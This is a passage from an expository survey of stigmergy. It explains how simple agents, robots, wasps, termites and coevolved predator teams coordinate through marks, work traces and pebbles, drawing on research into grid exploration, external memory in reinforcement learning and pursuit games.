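Steels's robots depend on the sound from the vehicle to get home. Simonin, Charpillet and Thierry (2007), in *Collective construction of numerical potential fields for the foraging problem*, did without it by having simulated agents write numbers on a grid until each number equalled the distance to the base. The base has the number 0. An agent senses only the four neighbouring cells. It moves to one that has no number yet, if there is one, and otherwise to any free neighbour at random. It then updates the cell where it stands:

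new value = min(old value, 1 + lowest value among the four neighbours)

An empty cell's value counts as infinite. If a neighbour is *n* steps from the base, this cell can be at most *n* + 1 steps away.

Take a grid of three by three cells with the base in the top left corner. Suppose that the agent goes right along the top row, down the right-hand side, left along the bottom, up the left-hand side and finally into the centre. It numbers the first six cells from 1 to 6, because at each of them the only neighbour with a number is the one it has just left. The next cell touches the base and gets 1, and the centre gets 2. If the agent then steps down to the bottom middle cell and left to the corner, it corrects both:

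```
After the first tour      Two steps later
     0  1  2                  0  1  2
     1  2  3                  1  2  3
     6  5  4                  2  3  4
```

The bottom middle cell now has a neighbour with the number 2, so its 5 becomes 3. The corner touches a cell with the number 1, so its 6 becomes 2. Every number is now the true distance.

An agent that has found something returns to the base by always moving to the neighbour with the lowest number. This works even while some numbers are still too high. The first number an agent writes in a cell is one more than a neighbour's, and numbers never rise afterwards, so every numbered cell except the base always has a lower neighbour and no agent gets stuck. The numbers also become exact eventually. Once every cell at distance *n* is right, the next visit to any cell at distance *n* + 1 makes that one right too, and agents that wander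 at random in a bounded space will eventually visit them all.

An agent that has found something rewrites the numbers in a different colour on its way home, to lead others to the find. An empty agent that comes upon coloured cells follows them towards higher numbers, away from the base. The agent that takes the last load changes the colour back on its way home. This removes the trail more cleanly than Steels's method, because a single agent erases all of it in one trip.

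Simonin and colleagues tried this on a grid of 40 by 40 cells, with 30% of the cells blocked and 20 sources to empty. Five agents needed 19,200 steps on average, ten needed 8,697 and 160 needed 574, though the time varied widely between runs. Doubling the number of agents roughly halved the time throughout. In a smaller world, where they averaged 5,000 runs for each team size, two agents were more than twice as fast as one, but by less than 3%, and eight were slightly less than eight times as fast.

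They also compared their agents with simulated ants that laid evaporating scent and always knew the direction of the base. In worlds with few obstacles, the number-writing agents finished sooner, although their lead fell from 73% to 37% as the world grew. When 30% of the cells were blocked, the ants got stuck in hollows because they kept heading straight for the base.

The comparison favours the numbers because the obstacles never moved. The update rule can only lower a number, so if a door closes on the shortest route, the numbers behind it stay too low, and an agent on its way home may step back and forth between two cells forever. Outdated scent would fade. The numbers also require a floor that can store them, perhaps with radio tags. Such a floor can hold much more information than the handful of movable pebbles that computer scientists have used to prove what a simple agent can explore.

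### Eighty-one pucks in one pile

Robots can coordinate through the traces their work leaves, without adding marks. Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg tested this with real robots in *From Local Actions to Global Tasks* (1994). They set out 81 small round pucks on a regular grid in an arena 2.5 metres square and released one to five robots, each about the size of a sheet of paper, with a C-shaped gripper in front for pushing pucks.

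The robots had three behaviours. By default, a robot drove straight ahead, pushing along any pucks in its way. If it detected a wall or another robot, it turned on the spot through a random angle and kept its pucks. If three or more pucks resisted the gripper, a switch made the robot back away from them and turn through a random angle. The robots had no radio, did not know where they were and had no instructions on where to build a pile.

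Within ten minutes most of the pucks lay in small clusters. Some then grew quickly while others broke up, until two or three large ones remained. Over a much longer period, pucks moved between these until there was only one cluster.

This surprised the researchers, because the robots could not tell three pucks from thirty. They attributed it to the shape of the piles. A robot that arrives with two pucks leaves them wherever it hits a pile, because the two pucks and the pile together trip the switch. Its chance of hitting a pile is proportional to the pile's width, which grows with the square root of the number of pucks, so a pile of 36 is twice as wide as a pile of 9 and receives pucks this way twice as often. A robot removes pucks only when it grazes a pile's edge, because a more direct hit trips the switch. Such removals are slightly less frequent for larger piles. Large piles therefore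 gain more and lose less than small ones, and since the number of pucks is fixed, the small piles eventually disappear.

Ants that gather their dead into cemeteries respond to the size of a pile. According to La Recherche (2002), pile size affects both where they drop a corpse and where they pick one up, since they are less likely to take one from a large pile. Beckers's robots respond to all piles alike, so any effect of pile size comes from geometry.

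The average time to finish fell as the group grew from one robot to three, but rose again with four and five. To find out why, Beckers and colleagues counted the encounters between robots in a separate 20-minute test for each group size. The number of possible pairs rises from three with three robots to six with four and ten with five, so encounters increase much faster than the number of robots. Each encounter occupies both robots for about four seconds. Four robots had just over 100 more encounters than three, which used up more than 13 of the 20 minutes of work that the fourth robot added.

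That still leaves a gain of nearly seven minutes, so lost time alone can't explain why four robots were slower than three. Damage to the piles probably explains the rest. Avoiding an obstacle takes priority over dropping pucks, so two robots that meet beside a pile turn away with pucks still in their grippers and can pull the pile apart. The exact best number of robots is uncertain because the experimenters ran each group size only three times.

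The robots never stopped when the job was done, because they had no way to detect that it was. They kept knocking a puck or two off the pile and bringing them back. If a robot broke down, the others treated it as an obstacle and soon collected the pucks it had been holding.

Chance determined where the robots built the pile, so the researchers tried to fix the place in advance with a saucer, which acted as the beginning of a pile. Three robots built the pile around it in 126 minutes, slightly longer than they usually took without it. When the researchers put down both a saucer and a larger plate, after 300 minutes the plate was sitting on top of most of the pucks and the robots were slowly pushing the saucer towards it. *Towards self-organising robot formations* describes how other researchers later used the same approach to sort pucks.

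### Shapes that prompt the next brick

A heap of gathered pucks can be any shape, but a nest needs a particular structure, so its builders have to put the right thing in the right place. Qualitative stigmergy allows this because the shape built so far can determine which action comes next.

When a paper wasp adds a cell to its comb, the new cell can share one, two or three walls with existing cells. Wasps strongly prefer sites with three walls, and Theraulaz and Bonabeau simulated the effect of this preference. Their artificial wasps added a cell to a three-wall site with probability 0.55 and to a two-wall site with probability 0.057, as real wasps do. They built a round comb like those in nature. When the artificial wasps instead built at every two-wall or three-wall site they came across, the comb grew uneven lobes.

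In one example, a comb of six cells has one site with three walls and four sites with two. If a wasp is equally likely to visit any of them, the next cell goes to the three-wall site with probability 0.55 / (0.55 + 4 × 0.057), or about 71%, compared with 20% if wasps had no preference for three-wall sites. This preference makes wasps finish one row before starting another, so the comb grows evenly on all sides. Several wasps can build at the same time because a new cell changes the choices only at the sites next to it.

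In their simulations, wasps that followed a lookup table built the more elaborate nests, some with an outer envelope. Two types of brick gave these wasps more distinct shapes to respond to, which matters because a table fails if the same local shape occurs at two stages that call for different bricks, as the mud wasp with its second funnel showed.

No simulated wasp has a picture of the finished nest or compares the nest with a goal. The plan exists only as a table of separate instructions for separate shapes, and every wasp carries a copy. Theorists therefore use building as an objection to the idea that joint work requires shared goals. Researchers wrote the table for the simulated wasps, while the rules real wasps follow evolved.

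Writing such a table by hand is hard because it is difficult to predict what a set of local rules will build. In *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (2014), Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal present a program that takes a structure specified by the user and generates rules guaranteed to produce it. They demonstrated the system with three small robots that carried bricks and climbed over the structure as they built it.

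These robots can climb only one brick at a time, so a misplaced brick can leave a step too high for any of them to pass, or a gap between two bricks that is too tight to fill. To prevent this, the program lays out one-way routes over the structure. A robot following a route compares the heights of neighbouring stacks and adds a brick only if the others will still be able to climb past. The order in which the bricks are laid depends on which robot arrives first, but the finished structure is always the same.

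What one robot has built determines where the next may build, and the robots do not send one another messages about the work. But they have more memory than a strictly reactive agent, since each stores the routes and final heights for the whole structure and tracks its position by counting its moves. The goal belongs to the user, and the robots would follow the rules in the same way whatever structure resulted.

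### What termites respond to

For decades, the usual explanation for why Grassé's termites add mud to an existing heap was the pheromone in the pellets. A heap that has just received several pellets smells stronger and attracts more. Theraulaz and Bonabeau explain that, in this account, there must be enough builders to renew the scent before it disappears. Pillars can form only above a critical density of builders, below which pellets stay scattered. In 1977 Deneubourg showed with a mathematical model that the same process could produce regularly spaced pillars.

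More recent experiments suggest that termites respond to the soil itself. Fouquet and colleagues (2014) found that, in the words of their title, "structure is a stronger stimulus than volatile marking" for the termite *Procornitermes araujoi*. In *Surface curvature guides early construction activity in mound-building termites* (2019), Calovi and colleagues put groups of *Macrotermes* workers on artificial surfaces coated with nest soil. After an hour, the amount of soil the termites had moved at each point depended on how sharply the surface curved there. The researchers also turned the surfaces to different angles and found that neither slope nor height had the same effect.

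Termites probably detect curvature by sensing how fast a surface dries. Facchini and colleagues, in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* (2024), gave *Coptotermes gestroi* termites arenas with ready-made bumps and ridges. The termites picked up pellets wherever they happened to be but dropped them mostly where the surface curved sharply or where two materials met. Water evaporated fastest from these places. Evaporation rises in proportion to curvature, so a termite can find the tip of a pillar by how quickly it dries. Each pellet dropped on the tip keeps it sharp, so the next termite finds the same cue.

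Moisture may also explain how a mound expands. In 2020 Bardunias and colleagues reported that the humid air inside a *Macrotermes* mound extends a short way beyond its surface, and that termites brought out more soil when shielded from drying air. The researchers suggest that workers move freely within this humid zone and drop their soil at its edge. The soil is moist, so it extends the zone further out.

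These experiments cover only a few species and mostly the early stages of building, and they do not show that scent plays no part. But if they are right, Grassé's original example of stigmergy relies mainly on work traces. The shape and wetness of the soil guide the next termite, and the shape, unlike a scent, remains while the builders are away.

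## What a mark can store

The mud wasp built a second funnel on top of the first because its only cue was a round hole. An agent that marks its surroundings can avoid such mistakes, because a mark can distinguish two places that would otherwise look the same. The mark then works as memory outside the agent. The amount of memory depends on how many arrangements of marks are possible, and its usefulness also depends on how far the agent has to walk to read them.

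### Places that look the same

A memoryless policy is a rule for choosing an action from the current observation alone. It assigns each observation either one action or probabilities over several actions. A strictly reactive agent follows a memoryless policy, so when two situations produce the same observation (perceptual aliasing), it has to treat them the same.

*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) uses the example of a cart that has to drive from an unloading bay at the left end of a corridor to a loading bay at the right end and back. The cart recognises both bays but cannot sense whether it is loaded. Suppose there are three places between the bays that all look alike. There the cart should go right on the way out and left on the way back. If it always goes right, it never brings the load home, and if it always goes left, it never reaches the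 load.

The cart will eventually finish the job if it tosses a coin at each of the three places. A random walk that starts at a wall takes n² steps on average to get n places away from it, so the cart needs about 16 steps to reach the load and 16 to return. With one bit of memory, it would need 8 steps for the round trip.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed that there is no limit to what such confusion can cost. Their example has two states that look the same and two actions. In each state, one action earns a reward R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action costs R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that pays in one state is the one that costs in the other. A reward counts for less the later it comes, by a factor γ for each step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 the totals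 are:

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| The agent can see which state it is in | 10 |
| It alternates between the two actions, starting with the wrong one | 8 |
| It tosses a fair coin at every step | 0 |
| It always takes the same action, with the luckier start | −8 |

All these totals grow in proportion to R, so the gaps between them can be as large as we like. The coin does better than a fixed action because a fixed action that is wrong once stays wrong forever. Alternating does almost as well as seeing the state, but the agent has to remember which action it took last. A switch that it flips at every step could store this, if the agent can reach the switch in both states.

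Finding the best memoryless policy is also hard. With 30 different observations and four possible moves, there are 4³⁰ policies without random choice, or about 10¹⁸. Peshkin and colleagues credit Michael Littman with the proof that finding the best of these is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that have no known ones. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, finding the best policy that can choose moves at random is NP-hard too. Marks do not make the search easier, because the agent still has to find a rule for everything it can observe, now including the marks, but they raise what the best policy can achieve.

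### Learning to set a bit

Peshkin and colleagues gave a learning agent one bit of memory outside itself. The agent observed the bit along with its surroundings and had two extra actions, one to set the bit and one to clear it. In the corridor, a good rule is to set the bit at the unloading bay, go right while it is set, clear it at the loading bay, and go left while it is clear. The policy is still memoryless because it depends only on the current observation, which includes the bit. With enough bits, the best policy of this kind is as good as any policy with memory.

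Each change of the bit takes a step. The agent could avoid the extra step by moving and writing in a single action, but then it would need a separate version of every move for each possible setting of the memory. Three bits would multiply the number of actions by eight.

The experiments tested two learning algorithms, SARSA and VAPS, in 50 runs of 1,000 trials each. In the five-place corridor, most runs of both settled on the shortest possible trip of nine steps (eight moves and one change of the bit). A few runs found it and then lost it. A harder version had two loading bays, and the agent received a penalty if it loaded at the wrong one. VAPS came close to the best policy there, but SARSA did not. After a penalty, SARSA marks down every choice in the trial equally, including the good ones, whereas VAPS marks down the unlikely choices most, and these are more often the ones that caused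 the penalty.

This bit is external only in a formal sense, because the cart can see it from everywhere. A controller with two internal states would do the same job. But the cart can see a crumb on the floor only at the place where it lies. With crumbs, the cart can drop one at each middle place on the way out and pick them up on the way back, going right where there is no crumb and left where there is one. This takes three crumbs instead of one bit. The cart must also drop the crumb and move on in a single action, because if it looked again before moving, it would see its own crumb and turn back.

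Agents can also benefit from marks they never learned to make. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made a certain other observation earlier. For example, a reader who folds down the corner of a page can tell from the fold that she has seen the page unfolded. The paper proves that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be deleted from it without losing information about what comes next.

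They then had simulated agents learn to find a goal on a grid of 13 by 13 cells, and varied the number of adjustable weights in each agent. Without a visible path, the simpler type of agent needed at least 256 weights for each action to reach the goal. With the shortest path drawn on the floor, 16 were enough. But the experimenters drew that path, so it showed the way to a goal that the agent had not yet found. Another experiment tested memory better, because the agent's own movements left a fading trail. The trail increased the total reward at nearly every size, but only the agent with 256 weights and a trail clearly did at least as well as a larger one without a trail.

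### Searching an endless line

The value of marks is easiest to calculate when an agent searches for food along an endless line of identical cells. The food lies at an unknown distance d to the left or right. The agent is a finite automaton, a controller with a fixed number N of internal states, like the ones Klyubin and colleagues evolved.

Without marks, every cell looks the same, so the agent's state alone determines what it does next. An agent with N states must return to an earlier state within N steps, and it then repeats the same moves for ever. *A Tight Bound for Asynchronous Collaborative Grid Exploration* (Brandt, Uitto and Wattenhofer, 2017) calls the displacement over one such cycle the travel vector. If the vector is zero, the agent stays within a bounded stretch of the line. If it points right, the agent drifts right for ever and never gets more than N cells to the left of its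 start. For example, an agent that repeatedly takes two steps right and one left moves one cell right every three steps and never visits the cells to the left of its start.

One pebble does not change this. Each time the agent leaves the pebble, it either returns within a limited number of steps or never does. If it keeps returning, it can do so in only N different states, so its visits eventually repeat in a cycle, and the agent and the pebble drift together just as the agent did alone.

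Two pebbles are enough. Both start in the agent's first cell, and the agent sets off to the right by these rules:

1. When walking right, keep going until there is a pebble. Carry it one cell further right, drop it and walk left.
2. When walking left, keep going until there is a pebble. Carry it one cell further left, drop it and walk right.

The agent needs four states, for walking and carrying in each direction. The pebbles can be identical, because once they lie apart, the agent always walks between them and meets only the one it is heading for. They mark the two ends of the explored stretch, and each sweep pushes one end out by a cell:

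| Cell reached for the first time | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 3 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps so far | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 |

Every sweep is one step longer than the last. The agent therefore reaches distance d on the right after 1 + 2 + … + (2d − 1) = 2d² − d steps, and on the left after 2d² + d. It eventually visits every cell, but it needs 20,100 steps to explore 100 cells on each side, and about 99% of those steps land on cells it has already visited.

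An agent that can count is much faster. It goes 1 cell to the right of the start, then 2 to the left of it, then 4 to the right, doubling the distance each time. It never needs more than 9d steps, which is 900 for food 100 cells away. But it has to store numbers that grow with d, which a finite automaton cannot do.

The pebbles store such a number in the distance between them. There are 4,950 ways to place two identical pebbles in different cells out of 100, which amounts to about 12 bits, while the agent's four states hold only 2. But the agent can detect only whether there is a pebble in its own cell, so it can't read the distance directly and has to walk all of it again to find out where to turn.

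A robot that inked every cell it visited could follow the same route without pebbles by turning round at each clean cell. It would need one mark for every cell, whereas two pebbles are enough for any distance because the agent can move them.

### Mazes and graphs

In computer science, a maze is a finite part of a square grid, and the agent exploring it has a compass. No finite automaton can explore every maze by itself, but one with enough pebbles can. According to *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents* (Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm, 2018), researchers reduced the number of pebbles needed from five to four and then to two. Blum and Kozen (1978) made the reduction to two in *On the power of the compass*, and Hoffmann later proved that one pebble is not enough.

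Blum and Kozen's method depends on the compass. As the agent follows a wall, it can use the pebbles to track how far north or south it has gone, and so find one particular corner of each obstacle, such as the southernmost. These corners let it link the obstacles into a tree, which it can then walk around systematically. According to *Algorithms for maze searching*, the agent is certain to find any object it can recognise in the maze, although it finishes without a map.

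A graph is harder to explore than a maze. It is a set of junctions, called vertices, joined by edges, and in this problem the junctions look alike except for how many edges they have. The edges at each junction are numbered, but there is no compass, and an edge's number doesn't indicate its direction. Blum and Kozen showed that three finite automata working together cannot explore every planar graph (one that can be drawn on paper without crossing edges). Rollik then proved that for any finite team of finite automata, however many states they have, there is a planar graph the team cannot fully explore.

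Disser and colleagues build their own traps from barriers, which are pieces of graph that a given number of agents cannot cross. They replace the edges of a larger graph with barriers that stop any group smaller than the whole team, so the agents can only move on if they stay close together. A close group has a limited number of combinations of states and relative positions, so it soon repeats itself, like the lone automaton on the line. Disser and colleagues can then arrange the graph so that the repeated route never leads out.

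These traps are much smaller than earlier ones. Ignoring constants, Rollik's trap for two agents with two states each has about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ vertices, and the new one has about 2¹⁰²⁴.

An extra agent can do anything a pebble can, so a single agent with a fixed number of pebbles also fails on some graphs. Disser and colleagues proved that an agent with constant memory needs a number of pebbles proportional to log log n to explore every graph with up to n vertices, and that this number is enough. It grows so slowly that squaring the size of the graph adds only a constant number of pebbles.

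The proof that this number is enough treats the positions of the pebbles as memory. An algorithm by Omer Reingold can explore any graph of n vertices with about log n bits of memory. With fewer bits it generally cannot visit every vertex, but it still visits many, and the agent can repeat the same tour. If the tour has 1,024 vertices, the position of one pebble on it stores 10 bits. The agent uses this memory to run the algorithm again, which produces a longer tour, and places more pebbles along it. Each round needs only a few pebbles and multiplies the memory by a constant factor. If the memory doubled each round, six rounds would be enough to go from one bit to the 40 or so bits that a graph with a trillion vertices requires.

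The agent can read or change this memory only by walking to the right place on the tour. Disser and colleagues therefore had it imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes a tape one square at a time.

They also compared pebbles with internal memory and with extra agents. A pebble is at least as useful as a bit of memory, because an agent with six states and six extra pebbles can imitate one with 64 states. It records the imitated agent's state by which pebbles it carries and which it leaves behind, but it walks three times as far because it has to go back for the ones it left. An extra agent is at least as useful as a pebble, since it can follow when "carried" and stand still when "dropped". Yet using agents instead of pebbles saves very little, because a team of agents with constant memory also needs a number of members proportional to log log n.

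More internal memory doesn't gradually reduce the number of pebbles an agent needs either. An agent with about log n bits needs none, but one with (log n)^c bits, for any constant c < 1, needs as many as an agent with almost no memory, up to a constant factor.

### Food on an open grid

*How many ants does it take to find the food?* (Emek, Langner and colleagues, 2014) studies the same kind of search on an endless grid without walls. The agents are finite automata that start together, have a compass and can sense one another only when they are in the same cell. An agent that waits for another therefore works as a mark.

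One walker with four markers shows how this can work. The markers lie due north, east, south and west of the start, all at the same distance. If the walker leaves the northern marker and alternates steps south and east, it arrives at the eastern one. It can continue from marker to marker, pushing each one cell outwards as it passes, and so search larger and larger diamonds. It takes roughly 4d² steps to cover the 2d² or so cells within distance d. This wastes far fewer steps than on the line, because each lap runs along the edge of the explored area instead of across it.

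Emek and colleagues showed that four agents are enough instead of these five, or three if the agents can choose at random. Both results hold even when the agents do not move in step. *Building a Nest by an Automaton* (2019) sums up later proofs that both numbers are the lowest possible. A single agent that wanders at random eventually reaches every cell, but according to *Ants* (2013), the average time it takes to reach a given cell is infinite.

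Brandt and colleagues explain why three agents that make no random choices cannot explore a whole grid. If all three stayed close together, their states and relative positions would repeat and the group would drift in one direction. So some of them must get further and further apart, with an agent travelling between them. The traveller has a fixed number of states and cycles through them on the way, so its state on arrival depends only on the remainder when the distance is divided by the cycle length. The agents can therefore get only a fixed amount of information from the distance, however large it grows. Eventually their pattern of movement repeats, and they explore at most about half of the grid.

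The same proof covers one agent with two pebbles. Two pebbles are therefore enough for every finite maze but not for an infinite empty grid, which has no walls to guide the agent.

Emek's group had conjectured that exploring an *n*-dimensional grid takes at least *n* + 1 agents. *Exploration of High-Dimensional Grids by Finite State Machines* (2019) shows that a constant number is enough for any *n*. The agents use their positions as a stack (a list in which only the last entry is accessible) to store the path they are exploring.

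### Delay and meaning

Because a mark can be read only where it lies, an agent may also read it late. Suppose two agents split the endless line, one going left and the other right. One finds the food after d steps, far sooner than the single agent with its pebbles. But a mark it leaves there is useless to the other, which is now 2d cells away and still walking. If the finder follows at the same speed, it never catches up. The other agent can learn of the find only if its rule makes it come back from time to time, which slows its exploration. Delay matters even more in tasks that require agents to act at the same moment.

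Marks are also little help to identical agents that start together. If two ants follow the same rule, make no random choices, and leave the same place at the same time, they see the same marks and take the same steps forever. *Optimal and Resilient Pheromone Utilization in Ant Foraging* (2015) studies ants whose only means of communication is a permanent mark. When the ants move in step, it assumes that they leave the nest one after another.

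The agents must also already share a rule for what a mark means. In the corridor with crumbs, a crumb means "go left" only because of the cart's rule. A second cart could drop crumbs on the way home and treat them as a sign to go right. Either cart would work alone, but in the same corridor each would misread the other's crumbs. Neither could correct the mistake from the crumbs, because a cart can only apply the rule it already has. A learning agent can acquire such a rule by trial and error, and evolution can produce one in a population, but in both cases the meaning comes from outside the mark.

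### How much detail a medium needs

Paredes García uses an axiomatic approach to study how much detail a shared medium can lose before the agents using it behave differently. For example, one shared store might time-stamp every entry, while a simpler store holds the same entries without time stamps. Many states of the detailed store then correspond to one state of the simple one. He proves that the simple store is enough exactly when agents respond to every detailed state as they would to the corresponding simple state.

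Permanent ink fails this test for a patrolling robot, because two equally dark tiles call for different responses if one was visited longer ago.

If the simple medium is not enough, the theory gives the minimum detail that must be added back. For each simple state, the medium must distinguish at least as many cases as there are different patterns of response. Suppose there are three notes on a board and an agent acts on the newest. The board only has to show which note is newest, not when each was written or their full order. If the agent should do nothing when no note is newest, the board must also show that case.

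Some actions cannot be carried over to the store without time stamps. An agent can overwrite an entry in either store, but no single action in the store without time stamps can overwrite an entry only when it is recent enough. A recent entry and an old one can look the same there, so the action could not change one and leave the other alone.

For a given group of agents, a difference between two marks counts as stored information only if at least one agent would respond to it. Painting the two pebbles on the line different colours would add nothing, because the agent would do the same with either.

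The theory covers only agents that act one at a time, and Paredes García works out only one pair of media in detail, the store with time stamps and the store without. His notion of equivalence also ignores effort and delay, so two media can count as equivalent even if the agents take far longer to do the same job in one of them. On the endless line, the agent spent almost all of its effort walking back to its marks.

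## Roles that evolve together without messages

Steels's rock collectors and Beckers's puck pushers worked in teams whose members all followed the same rules. In other teams, the members follow different rules that work only in combination, as when one hunter drives the prey and another lies in wait. A designer can write these roles, the agents can agree on them by exchanging messages, or the roles can evolve. When roles evolve, reactive agents can divide up a job even if none of them can sense the others.

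### One score for the whole team

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random controllers, tests them on a task and breeds the next generation from the best, with small random changes. In cooperative coevolution, each team member has its own population. The algorithm draws one controller from each population, tests them together and gives each one the team's score.

A controller's score therefore depends on its partners, which makes the populations diverge. Suppose the first population happens to contain many predators that approach the prey from the south. In the second population, a predator that also comes from the south adds little, while one that waits in the north helps to trap the prey and scores higher. Its descendants spread, and predators in the first population that are better at approaching from the south then score higher in turn. A small accidental difference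 grows, as it does when ants choose between two equal branches, but here the success of a behaviour in one population favours a different behaviour in the other.

The shared score is essential. *Coevolution of Role-Based Cooperation in Multiagent Systems* (Yong and Miikkulainen, 2009) describes earlier work by Tucker Balch in which robots all learned the same behaviour when each received its own reward, but learned different ones when they shared a reward. The drawback is that a good controller with poor partners scores poorly, so the algorithm has to try each controller in several teams and average the results.

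### A prey as fast as its hunters

Yong and Miikkulainen evolved teams of three simulated predators on a 100-by-100 grid that wraps round, so an agent that leaves at one edge reappears at the opposite one. The predators start side by side in the bottom left corner and the prey starts anywhere. Each agent moves one cell at a time, north, south, east or west. The prey always flees directly from the nearest predator, and the team has 150 moves to get one predator onto the prey's cell. Simply chasing the prey never works, because it keeps its distance and there is no wall to trap it against.

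Neural networks, which turn inputs into actions through weighted connections, controlled the predators. The researchers compared three schemes in ten runs each. They began with a prey that stood still and made it faster and more evasive in six stages, because predators that faced the final task from the start rarely got close enough to the prey to learn to catch it.

| Control scheme | What a network receives | Weights per network | Generations needed |
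|---|---|---|---|
| One network moves all three predators | The prey's position relative to each predator | 189 | Over 50% more than the broadcasting teams |
| Each predator has a network and broadcasts its position | The positions of the prey and both teammates | 88 | More than twice as many as the silent teams |
| Each predator has a network and is silent | The prey's position | 21 | Fewest |

The silent predators were strictly reactive and responded only to the prey. In the broadcasting teams, over 90% of actions depended on where teammates were.

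The silent teams relied on a single strategy, with one blocker and two chasers. The chasers move east and the blocker moves west as long as the prey is not directly above or below them. The prey runs east from the chasers until they are close to it on its south side, then turns north. This puts it in line with the predators, which triggers the second stage. The chasers then follow the prey north, while the blocker moves only sideways to stay in its column.

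The prey runs off the top of the grid and comes up from the bottom towards the blocker. The chasers never gain on the prey, but they come one row closer to the blocker with every step. They start at most about 100 rows from the blocker, counting northwards round the grid, so the prey runs out of room within about 100 moves. The predators do not have to switch to the second stage at the same moment.

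### The prey as a medium

One predator's move changes where the prey goes, and the prey's new position prompts the other predators' next moves. Yong and Miikkulainen call this stigmergy. The silent predators sense only the prey, so they can influence one another only through it.

The claim mostly passes the test of removing an agent. If a chaser vanished, the prey would still be where the chaser had driven it, and the blocker would respond to that position, much as Klyubin's second agent responded to a box the first had pushed. But the prey moves at every step, in a direction that depends on the predators near it now, so the chaser's effect does not last as a heap of mud does. The prey's position is at best a short-lived work trace.

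The trace also explains only part of the coordination. It prompts each predator to play its role, but the roles complement each other because the predators evolved together before the hunt. Yong and Miikkulainen showed this by evolving three predators separately and then putting them together. These predators sensed the prey just as the silent team did, but all three chased it in the same direction and never caught it.

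Each broadcasting predator received its teammates' positions, as it would if it could see them, and could not choose what to send or when. The experiment therefore shows that this extra information slowed evolution, not that messages in general do. In a later study from the same group, *Evolution of a Communication Code in Cooperative Tasks* (Rawal, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2012), two predators evolved the content of their messages while they hunted a slower prey. Averaged over five runs, they did slightly better than predators that received each other's positions.

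### Testing the silent teams

The silent networks were much smaller than the others, so they may have evolved faster only because they had fewer weights to adjust. To check this, Yong and Miikkulainen gave all three schemes networks of the same size and fed random numbers into the inputs that a scheme did not use. The ranking stayed the same, and the silent teams took no longer than before. Random inputs are easy to discard because they never help, whereas teammates' positions help a little from the start, so the networks come to depend on them.

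The researchers then started the broadcasting teams with the weights on teammates' positions set to zero. These teams evolved about three times as fast as ordinary broadcasting teams, matching the silent teams, and only 14% of their actions depended on their teammates. So broadcasting teams can find the division into roles if they start close to it.

When the predators started in random places, every scheme took longer, but the order was the same.

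To test whether fixed roles were brittle, the researchers also made the prey three times as fast and let it move at random 20% or 50% of the time. The silent teams still caught it in about half of the tests and did significantly better than the broadcasting teams, which switched strategies in response to its erratic moves. Neither kind of team could cope with a prey that always moved right, because it ignored the predators and they could not drive it.

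Even with broadcasts, teams of three identical predators solved the task in only three of 100 runs, probably because the predators all made the same moves at the start and had no way to settle who would block. Without broadcasts, three identical predators that start almost side by side would behave like the predators evolved alone.

### Surrounding the prey

The original pursuit game, which Miroslav Benda and colleagues at Boeing introduced in the mid-1980s, has a different goal. Four predators must occupy the four cells next to the prey at the same time. If only three are in place, the prey can leave through the gap.

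In 1990 Larry Stephens and Matthias Merx had each predator head for the nearest of the four cells around the prey, but the predators could not see one another and often blocked each other on the way to the same cell. Richard Korf's 1992 rule draws each predator towards the prey and pushes it away from the closest other predator, so that they arrive from different sides. This requires predators to see their teammates, but not to exchange messages. The rule worked very well, especially on grids that allowed diagonal moves, and Korf concluded that explicit cooperation is rarely necessary.

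Haynes and Sen (1996), in *Evolving Behavioral Strategies in Predators and Prey*, evolved programs for both predators and prey. They expected an arms race, with each side forcing the other to improve. Instead, a simple prey appeared that picked a direction at random and kept going, and the predators consistently failed to catch it. Most predators in such games do well because the prey stays in one area, which this one did not. Haynes and Sen later showed that Korf's rules also fail in some versions of the game.

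Jim and Giles made the game harder still in *Talking Helps* (2000). Their four predators moved at the same time as the prey and no faster, on a wrapped grid of 30 by 30 cells. They could not see one another. Each predator sensed only whether the prey was 0, 1, 2 or at least 3 cells away, and in which of eight directions, which makes 32 situations. The predators had no internal state, and all four used the same lookup table.

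The predators could also write to a message board. At every step, each wrote a short string of bits, and all four read the whole board before their next move. With one bit each, the board has 2⁴ = 16 possible states, so the table grows from 32 entries to 512. With two bits each, there are 256 states and 8,192 entries. A genetic algorithm had to find both what to write and how to respond.

Giles and Jim (2003) report in *Learning Communication for Multi-agent Systems* that silent predators could not reliably catch the prey that ran straight. Predators with the message board caught it every time, and those with two bits each were faster than those with one. Against a prey that moved at random, one bit was enough. Longer message strings took more generations to evolve, but Giles and Jim saved much of that time by evolving a one-bit language first and then extending it.

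The researchers could not work out what the strings meant. The same symbol corresponded to different situations depending on what else was on the board. Another team could not have used the language for a different problem, since it was tied to these predators' strategy.

### Why the two games disagree

In Yong and Miikkulainen's game, the predators only have to approach from different sides at roughly the right time. When predators must instead surround the prey, they have to occupy four particular cells at the same moment, and they can get in each other's way. Jim and Giles describe a predator that wants to move south but senses the same thing whether the way is free or blocked by a teammate it can't see. This is called perceptual aliasing, and a message from the teammate can resolve it.

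The prey also differs. Yong and Miikkulainen's prey flees the nearest predator, so its path contains information about the whole team. Jim and Giles's prey does not react to the predators, so unless one of them blocks its way, its path contains no information about where they are, and it cannot serve as a medium. The silent teams in the other game failed against this kind of prey.

The message board carries information between predators, but it also stores what each predator wrote at the last step. This gives a team without internal states four or eight bits of shared memory, so some of the improvement may come from memory rather than from communication between predators.

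Jim and Giles's predators were clones, so they could not evolve separate roles. Giles and Jim found that roles also help in the surrounding game. They wrote one set of predators that only approached the prey and another in which each predator received a side (north, south, east or west) at the start of the hunt. The predators with assigned sides caught the prey faster. Both sets often got stuck until the researchers made them occasionally move at random, after which they caught the prey in every run.

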